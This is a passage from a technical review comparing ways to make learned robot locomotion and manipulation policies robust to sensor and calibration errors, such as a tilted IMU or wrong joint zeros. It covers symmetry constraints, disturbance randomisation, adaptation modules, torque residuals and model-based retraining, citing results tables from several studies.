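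On LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark of ten pick-and-place tasks, the network succeeded in 97.3 per cent of episodes, and in 97.7 per cent after the axes were rotated. A conventional network with 27 times as many parameters fell from 95.2 to 0.5 per cent. The conventional network had fitted the training data more closely, and Magassouba suggests this was partly because it exploited the axis convention that the data happened to use.

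Unlike a rotation of the axes, a wrong joint zero makes the description of the arm incorrect. To test the effect of this error, Magassouba added a constant random offset, drawn once per episode, to each joint angle the policy received and left the simulated arm unchanged.

| Typical error per joint | Average displacement of the hand | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25° | 5 mm | loses less than 2 points |
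| 0.5° | 10 mm | loses less than 2 points |
| 1° | 20 mm | sharp decline |
| 2° | 41 mm | sharp decline |

A hand-written controller given the same readings lost up to 6 points at the two smaller errors and also dropped sharply at the larger ones. The factory model of a Franka arm, a common research robot, misplaces the hand by 3 to 9 mm, so the learned policy would tolerate ordinary calibration errors. The test was only in simulation, and the network's design doesn't yet cover legged or wheeled robots.

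The curve is flat for small errors because the task tolerates them. A gripper can close on an object that is a centimetre off, and the benchmark accepts a placement within 3 cm. The attempt fails once the error is too large for the grasp to tolerate. For a balancing robot, the number of falls would also stay flat for small errors, but the robot's drift would not.

### Left-right symmetry

Most legged robots are nearly mirror images of themselves, and designers increasingly build this into the network. A symmetric policy satisfies

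π(Mo) = Mπ(o),

where M exchanges left and right in the readings o and in the commands. If the robot stumbles to the left, the policy responds with the exact mirror image of its response to the same stumble to the right.

*Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) describes two ways to build symmetry into a controller. Adding a mirrored copy of each training sample encourages symmetry, while tying the network's weights together guarantees it. *SSR* combines both methods for a humanoid with a depth camera. Its encoder has tied weights, so the software can mirror the encoder's compact output instead of processing every image twice.

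*Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares tied weights with a penalty on asymmetric responses, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid.

| Policy | Mismatch between mirrored commands | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 0.31 rad | 16.4 cm/s |
| Penalty | 0.08 rad | 13.9 cm/s |
| Tied weights | 0 | 9.9 cm/s |

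The penalty removed about three quarters of the mismatch, but the robot still tended to veer left. Training balances a penalty against the reward, so some dependence usually remains, whereas a constraint on the weights eliminates it.

But left-right symmetry does not stop a policy from depending on a pitch offset. Nie and colleagues use a mirror transformation that flips the signs of roll rate, yaw rate and the sideways component of gravity, but leaves pitch rate and the fore-and-aft component of gravity unchanged. A robot with a 1° forward pitch offset therefore has a mirror image with the same offset. Because the constraint does not link the policy's behaviour at different pitch offsets, a perfectly symmetric policy can drift forwards at any speed.

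Even for roll, symmetry only makes left and right offsets cause equal and opposite drifts, but does not cancel them. A robot with no roll offset therefore has no built-in bias toward either side.

A two-wheeled balancing robot is often nearly symmetric from front to back as well, and a designer could impose that symmetry in the same way. In the pendulum, reversing the signs of all the readings would then reverse the command, so the drift would satisfy v*(−b) = −v*(b) and would be zero at zero offset. The slope of the drift against the offset would still be −k₁/k₃, so the symmetry would not make the drift any less sensitive to the offset.

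## Randomising different things and adapting on the robot

Symmetry constraints and sensitivity penalties restrict how a policy uses its readings. Engineers can also keep the policy's design and train it on different disturbances, or let it adjust while it runs on the robot. Most published tests of these methods change the robot's mass, its motors or the floor, so they give only indirect evidence about a pitch offset.

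### Tilt errors that last

Ordinary simulated noise changes at every step and affects each reading independently, whereas a real orientation error lasts for a while and affects everything the software calculates from the orientation.

During training, *HuB* perturbs the humanoid's measured orientation and uses the perturbed value to calculate the direction of gravity, the rate of turn in the body's frame and the positions of the limbs in the reference motion. If each quantity had its own independent error, a policy could cancel part of one error by comparing readings. That wouldn't work on a real robot, where an error in a single chip shifts all of these quantities together.

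The error X, in degrees, follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back towards zero:

dX/dt = −25X + 250ε,

where ε is a new random number at each step, with a standard deviation of 1. The pull makes an error fade in about 40 milliseconds. If the software applies this equation at the robot's control rate of 50 Hz, each step halves the old error and adds a new one of about 5°. The total is then typically almost 6°. Averaged over the half second of history that the policy receives, the error is still about 2°, but over ten seconds it averages less than half a degree.

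A policy trained this way learns to expect tilt errors to pass quickly, but a mounting error is constant. Adding a constant to X, drawn once per episode, would simulate the mounting error and include it in every reading derived from X. *HuB* doesn't add such a constant, but it does shift the torso's centre of mass, as Liu and colleagues do. The shift is up to 10 cm, equivalent to about 4° of lean.

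In simulation, leaving the IMU error out of training reduced success from 100 to 92 per cent on a one-legged pose with the torso horizontal, and from 100 to 93 per cent on a high kick. The standing foot also slipped about three times as fast or more. These tests used the same kind of error as the training, which favours the policy trained with it, and no test used a constant tilt. On the real robot, the full recipe completed 24 of 25 attempts at five poses, compared with 4 of 25 for an earlier method. The two differ in much more than their IMU errors, so the hardware result doesn't isolate the effect of including IMU error in training.

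### A constant torque at every joint

Other researchers put the constant disturbance in the motors. Random force injection, first used on robot arms, pushes the simulated joints with new random forces at every step. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, extended it with a torque offset τ_o, drawn for each joint at the start of an episode and held until the end:

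τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d q' + τ_o.

Here q* is the target angle, q is the measured angle, and K_p and K_d are the joint's stiffness and damping. The offset shifts the angle where the joint settles by τ_o/K_p. Their four-legged ANYmal C robot has a K_p of 80, so an offset of 20 N·m, the smallest limit they compared, moves a joint by 0.25 radians (14°).

A wrong joint zero would produce the same extra torque. But the encoders in this simulation still report the true angle, so the policy can observe a posture error that a wrong zero would hide.

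Campanaro and colleagues trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another, on 50 random flights of stairs per setting. They varied the trunk's mass from 22 to 65 kg in the tests, but had trained only at 27 kg. On average, policies trained with the torque offset had a 53 per cent higher success rate than policies trained with random forces alone. A mixture, in which half the simulated robots received offsets and half received random forces, did about as well as offsets alone. The constant offset therefore seems to account for most of the gain. Both approaches came close to the performance of a standard method that randomises the robot's parameters directly and uses a separate network to model its motors.

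They also found that with forces above 5 N on the trunk, the robot learned to hop on all four legs at once. This gait resisted pushes but wasted energy, so they disturbed only the joints. Averaging over disturbances favours cautious gaits, and this one was unsuitable for the real robot.

In hardware demonstrations, ANYmal C carried an arm that its policy had never trained with, and the smaller Unitree A1 robot recovered from kicks and slips. The demonstrations did not include counts of successes and failures.

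The pendulum model shows why a motor offset is a poor substitute for a pitch offset. Suppose the wheels accelerate at u + d instead of u, where d is constant. The robot can settle only when u = −d, so its drift is

v* = −d/k₃.

The drift from a pitch offset is −k₁b/k₃, which also depends on the pitch gain k₁. Training against motor offsets rewards a high speed gain k₃, and a higher k₁ allows a higher k₃ before the robot becomes unstable. With k₂ = 8, raising k₁ from 19.6 to 60 reduces the smallest possible drift from a motor offset by 40 per cent but increases the smallest possible drift from a pitch offset by about 80 per cent. Training against motor offsets could therefore make a policy drift more when there is a pitch offset.

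### Random networks in place of random parameters

A torque offset is a simple case of a more general idea. Changing a simulated robot's mass or friction has the same effect on its motion as adding some torque that depends on its state. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, write domain randomisation in this form:

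M(q)q'' + C(q, q') + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_input + τ_DR(s; p).

The terms on the left describe the nominal robot's inertia, motion-dependent forces, weight and ground contact. The last term collects everything that changes when the software draws new parameters p, and it depends on the state s.

The simulator's formulas limit the torques this term can represent. If the simulated gears are rigid, for example, no choice of mass or friction makes them behave like springs. Cha and colleagues replace τ_DR with the output of a small, untrained neural network whose weights are redrawn for each episode. The output stays within 50 N·m at the joints and 80 N on the body. Half the simulated robots receive no disturbance, which was necessary for learning a proper gait.

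This network has no constant terms, so its output is zero when all its inputs are zero. But when the robot is standing, the inputs for gravity direction and foot contacts aren't zero, so the network still applies a roughly steady torque that differs between episodes. The equivalence applies only to physics, not to sensor readings. Adding torque can't make the IMU read 1° while the robot is level, so this training doesn't simulate a tilted IMU chip.

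To make the comparison fair, Cha and colleagues tried three sets of ranges for ordinary domain randomisation. The table lists some of the limits and the error in forward speed at the highest command used in training.

| Ranges | Link mass | Motor constant | Delay | Forward speed error (RMS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | ±40% | ±20% | up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
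| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The narrow ranges gave the largest error, even though the test robot had nominal parameters. This is probably because the policies were tested in a different simulator from the one used for training, so there was still some mismatch. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed with the ranges. The table supports tuning the width of the ranges, but none of the three recipes isolates a pitch offset.

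The new method showed no visible loss of performance in the nominal test, where its forward speed error was 0.134 m/s. In a further test, 2,048 simulated robots per method walked forward at 0.4 m/s for 20 seconds, with random pushes, sensor noise and a sensor bias whose size Cha and colleagues don't give. The new method had been trained without either the noise or the bias.

| Training method | Success within the training ranges | Success about 10% beyond them | Spread of sideways drift beyond them |
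|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 94.1% | 89.5% | 2.0 m |
| Force injection | 82.3% | 77.9% | 2.1 m |
| Random torque networks | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2.2 m |

The average sideways drift was close to zero for every method because drifts to the left and right cancelled, but individual robots still ended up around two metres to one side after walking 8 metres. So the new method prevented most of the falls but did not reduce the drift, though the test doesn't show how much of that drift came from the sensor bias.

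Cha and colleagues then tested the policies on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg. On the laboratory floor, policies from all three methods followed commands about equally well. The researchers then fitted heavier feet and extra batteries and made the robot walk on a soft gym mat. All three policies trained with domain randomisation fell, and all three trained with torque networks kept walking. Some of those trained with force injection also finished. If the method made no difference, a three-to-none split in favour of torque networks would occur one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

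An earlier version of the study by Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), with the same title, ranked domain randomisation above force injection, the reverse of the later version. In the earlier version's tests on the laboratory floor, all the policies trained with the new method walked, as did two of the three trained with domain randomisation, but none of those trained with force injection did. The new method came first in both versions even though the training setup changed between them, so its lead is more dependable than the order of the other two.

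Neither version tests Campanaro and colleagues' torque offset fairly, because both replaced it with a random change of up to 20 per cent in motor strength. Scaling a torque of zero still gives zero, so both versions lacked the constant part of the disturbance.

The 2025 version also reports that the comparison policies drifted severely on the real robot until the researchers added an encoder for a long history of readings. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the drift, but the result is direct hardware evidence that memory can reduce it.

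### Estimating hidden parameters from recent motion

An encoder trained only on reward may never learn to represent a pitch offset. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues introduced for four-legged robots in 2021, gives the encoder an explicit target. In simulation, one network compresses the simulator's true parameters into a short code, and the policy trains with that code as an input. A second network then learns to predict the code from recent sensor readings and commands. On the real robot, where the true parameters are unknown, the policy uses the predicted code.

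Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, built a version of RMA to compare with their own method. This version has a code of 32 numbers and a history of 25 steps, or half a second. If the change in wheel speed were measured with an error of 0.05 m/s, an offset estimated from half a second of motion would be uncertain by about 0.6°, according to the averaging formula for the pendulum. Such an estimate is precise enough to correct a large offset but not a small one.

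The explicit target only partly solves the problem of weak incentives. The second network learns to match the code even when reward barely depends on it, but the code itself comes from a policy trained to maximise reward. If correcting a slow drift adds almost no reward, the code may leave out the offset.

The module also learns only about parameters that training varied. If the simulator shifts the centre of mass but never tilts the IMU, the module could still handle a tilted IMU on the wheeled pendulum, where both errors produce the same readings and motion. It would mistake the tilt for a shift in the centre of mass, but the correction would be right. On a humanoid, where a tilted IMU's readings are also inconsistent with those from the leg joints, the estimate could be wrong.

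*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) trains a recurrent network to predict the hidden parameter itself instead of a code. The network is part of a learner that trains inside its own learned model of the task. On five simulated tasks with unknown masses, friction or motor strengths, the average score rose from 473 to 669.

Their comparisons show that networks can easily fail to use such information. Adding the hidden parameter as a prediction target, without changing the rest of the system, lowered the score to 442. Passing this prediction to the policy and critic only brought it back to 473. The improvement required a separate recurrent estimator whose output also fed the learned model.

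The benefit depended on the task. When a robot arm had to sort objects by their hidden mass, the score rose from 168 to 555. On a throwing task, the new method scored 789, lower than the 946 scored by a simpler learner with no estimator. An offset estimate would similarly help most when a policy's reward clearly depends on removing drift.

### Torque residuals as an extra reading

Yang and colleagues' own method gives the policy a new reading instead of asking it to infer the load from its history. Their software compares the torques commanded at the joints with the torques that a simple model of the robot predicts. The model treats the trunk as bolted in place and ignores the ground. The difference, or residual, is

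r = M_f(q)q'' + h_f(q, q') − τ_cmd,

where M_f is the model's inertia, h_f collects gravity and motion-dependent forces, and τ_cmd is the commanded torque. In a standing robot, r mostly reflects how much weight each leg carries. A load on the front increases the residuals of the front legs.

Calculating r directly would require joint accelerations, which are noisy. The software instead uses the joints' momentum to maintain an estimate that follows

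r̂' = L(r − r̂), with L = 2 per second.

The estimate therefore lags by about half a second and smooths out most of the variation within each stride. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on its error. With their settings, the error eventually stays below 24β if the residual changes by at most β per step, so the estimate becomes exact if the residual is constant.

This suits a misplaced centre of mass on a legged robot. For example, a 40 kg humanoid standing with its centre of mass 1 cm in front of its ankles needs about 4 N·m of ankle torque. Tilting the IMU doesn't change that torque, so in principle the residual gives the policy a measure of balance independent of the IMU. The residual would be of little use on a two-wheeled robot, which needs almost no motor torque on level ground whether it stands still or drifts steadily.

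All the policies in the comparison were trained on flat ground with the same reward and randomisation, including up to 3 kg of added mass. Yang and colleagues tested one policy of each kind on five types of terrain, with the trunk's mass multiplied by up to three. They simulated each combination 1,024 times and counted a run as a success if the robot covered 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling.

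| Policy | Average success | Trunk mass × 2.5 | Trunk mass × 3 | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.2% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.138 m/s |
| Adaptive torque correction | 61.2% | 44.9% | 0.2% | 0.112 m/s |
| RMA | 81.7% | 84.6% | 36.4% | 0.097 m/s |
| Residual reading | 87.1% | 87.4% | 64.5% | 0.105 m/s |

The residual was clearly better than RMA only at the heaviest load. At 2.5 times the normal trunk mass it was slightly better, and the averages imply that RMA was slightly ahead at the lighter loads. Overall, RMA followed speed commands a little more accurately. It also succeeded more often on rough slopes, at 74 per cent compared with 65 for the residual.

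In another simulation, the trunk's mass doubled while the robot was walking. The error in forward speed rose from roughly 0.08 to 0.09 m/s with the residual, and from 0.075 to 0.125 m/s without adaptation. The residual can therefore respond to a load that changes during a run.

These loads make the robot heavier without necessarily moving its centre of mass forwards or backwards. The hardware tests on a DeepRobotics Lite3 quadruped included one with 2.5 kg attached to one side. Each policy was tested in three trials. Without adaptation, the robot kept leaning towards the load and veered off course. With the residual, it soon returned to nearly level and kept its heading.

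If that load was 15 cm from the robot's midline, it moved the whole robot's centre of mass by almost 3 cm. Training had moved the trunk's centre of mass by up to 3 cm either way, which moves the whole robot's by only about 1.5 cm, so the test would have gone well beyond the training range. Of the hardware tests in this group, this one is the closest to a pitch-offset test, although the offset was sideways and affected roll.

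The robot with the residual also carried 8.5 kg without falling, while the one without it failed at 6.5 kg. In three drops from a 20 cm platform, the robot with the residual landed safely every time, while the one without it always fell. The hardware tests did not include RMA, so they don't show whether the residual is better than an adaptation module on a real robot. On hardware, Yang and colleagues also gave the policy its five most recent observations, which they found critical for reducing vibration. They don't make clear whether the policy without adaptation had the same history.

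### Retraining in a model of the real robot

Adaptation modules and residuals change the policy's inputs and leave its weights fixed. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the weights, using data recorded from the real robot.

1. In simulation, they train a policy and a dynamics model together. The model is a neural network that predicts the robot's next readings from its recent readings and commands.
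2. They run several versions of the policy on the real robot, including unfinished ones and ones with added random motion, to record a variety of behaviour.
3. They retrain the part of the model that predicts the readings on these recordings.
4. They train the policy further with PPO inside the corrected model, without using the robot again.

The readings in the model are the rate of turn, the direction of gravity and the joint angles and speeds. A policy retrained in the model can only be as good as the model's predictions allow. Dai and colleagues divide the model's error on the real robot into two parts,

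ε_target ≤ ε_pre + ε_shift.

The first part is the model's error on the average simulated robot. The second is the error in its correction for the difference between that robot and the real one. Ordinary learning from a model doesn't have the second part, because the model trains and operates on the same system.

The recordings only need to cover behaviour close to the original policy's, because PPO limits how far each update moves the policy. This also makes data collection safer, since none of the recorded policies has to act wildly.

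The approach can in principle handle a constant pitch offset from any cause. If the chip is tilted so that the pitch reading is 1° when the robot is balanced, the recordings will show that the robot doesn't begin to fall at 1°. The model can learn this without identifying whether the chip or a misplaced battery is responsible.

Retraining in the corrected model also removes the difficulty that memoryless policies have with a range of offsets, because the offset there has one fixed value. Even a memoryless policy could learn to stand still at that value. If the robot later picks up a box, the offset changes and the policy needs new recordings.

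Slow drift may be harder to remove than falls. The reward depends on the body's speed, which the robot doesn't measure. The part of the model that predicts speed learns only in simulation and stays fixed during the correction. If it relies partly on the tilt reading, an offset could bias its predictions, and the policy would learn to keep the predicted speed near zero while the robot still drifted.

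Dai and colleagues tested the method on a real two-legged robot and report that it walked with a payload of 80 per cent of its own weight and on an oiled floor. These conditions change the dynamics severely, but they do not test the effect of a tilted sensor.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Constant pitch offset | Beyond the training range | Cost in normal use | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
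| Lasting IMU error (*HuB*) | only as a centre-of-mass shift | not tested for tilt | not measured with an accurate IMU | 24 of 25 attempts, effect not isolated |
| Torque offset (Campanaro and colleagues) | constant error in the motors, not the readings | works at up to about twice the training mass, less reliably at the extremes | strong forces on the trunk produce a wasteful gait | demonstrations on two quadrupeds |
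| Random torque networks (Cha and colleagues) | steady torque, no tilt error | 98.4% success at 10% beyond | none visible in simulation | three of three policies on a soft mat |
| RMA (as built by Yang and colleagues) | only if training varies it | 36.4% success at three times the trunk mass | lowest speed error of four policies | not in their hardware tests |
| Residual reading (Yang and colleagues) | a shifted load on a legged robot | 64.5% success at three times the trunk mass | very small | off-centre load, three trials |
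| Retraining in a learned model (Dai and colleagues) | any fixed cause, in principle | payload of 80% of the robot's weight | new recordings after each change | two-legged robot |

The success rates come from different robots and tasks, so only the two figures from Yang and colleagues are directly comparable.

For a tilted IMU, the easiest change would be to draw a constant tilt for each episode and apply it through *HuB*'s scheme, so that all the derived readings shift together. An adaptation module could then learn to estimate that tilt from the robot's motion, with the true tilt as the training target. Retraining on recorded data makes more sense when the cause is unknown and unlikely to change, as with a chip soldered slightly crooked. Of these methods, only the adaptation modules and the residual are built to respond to an offset that changes during a run, as happens each time a robot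 picks something up.
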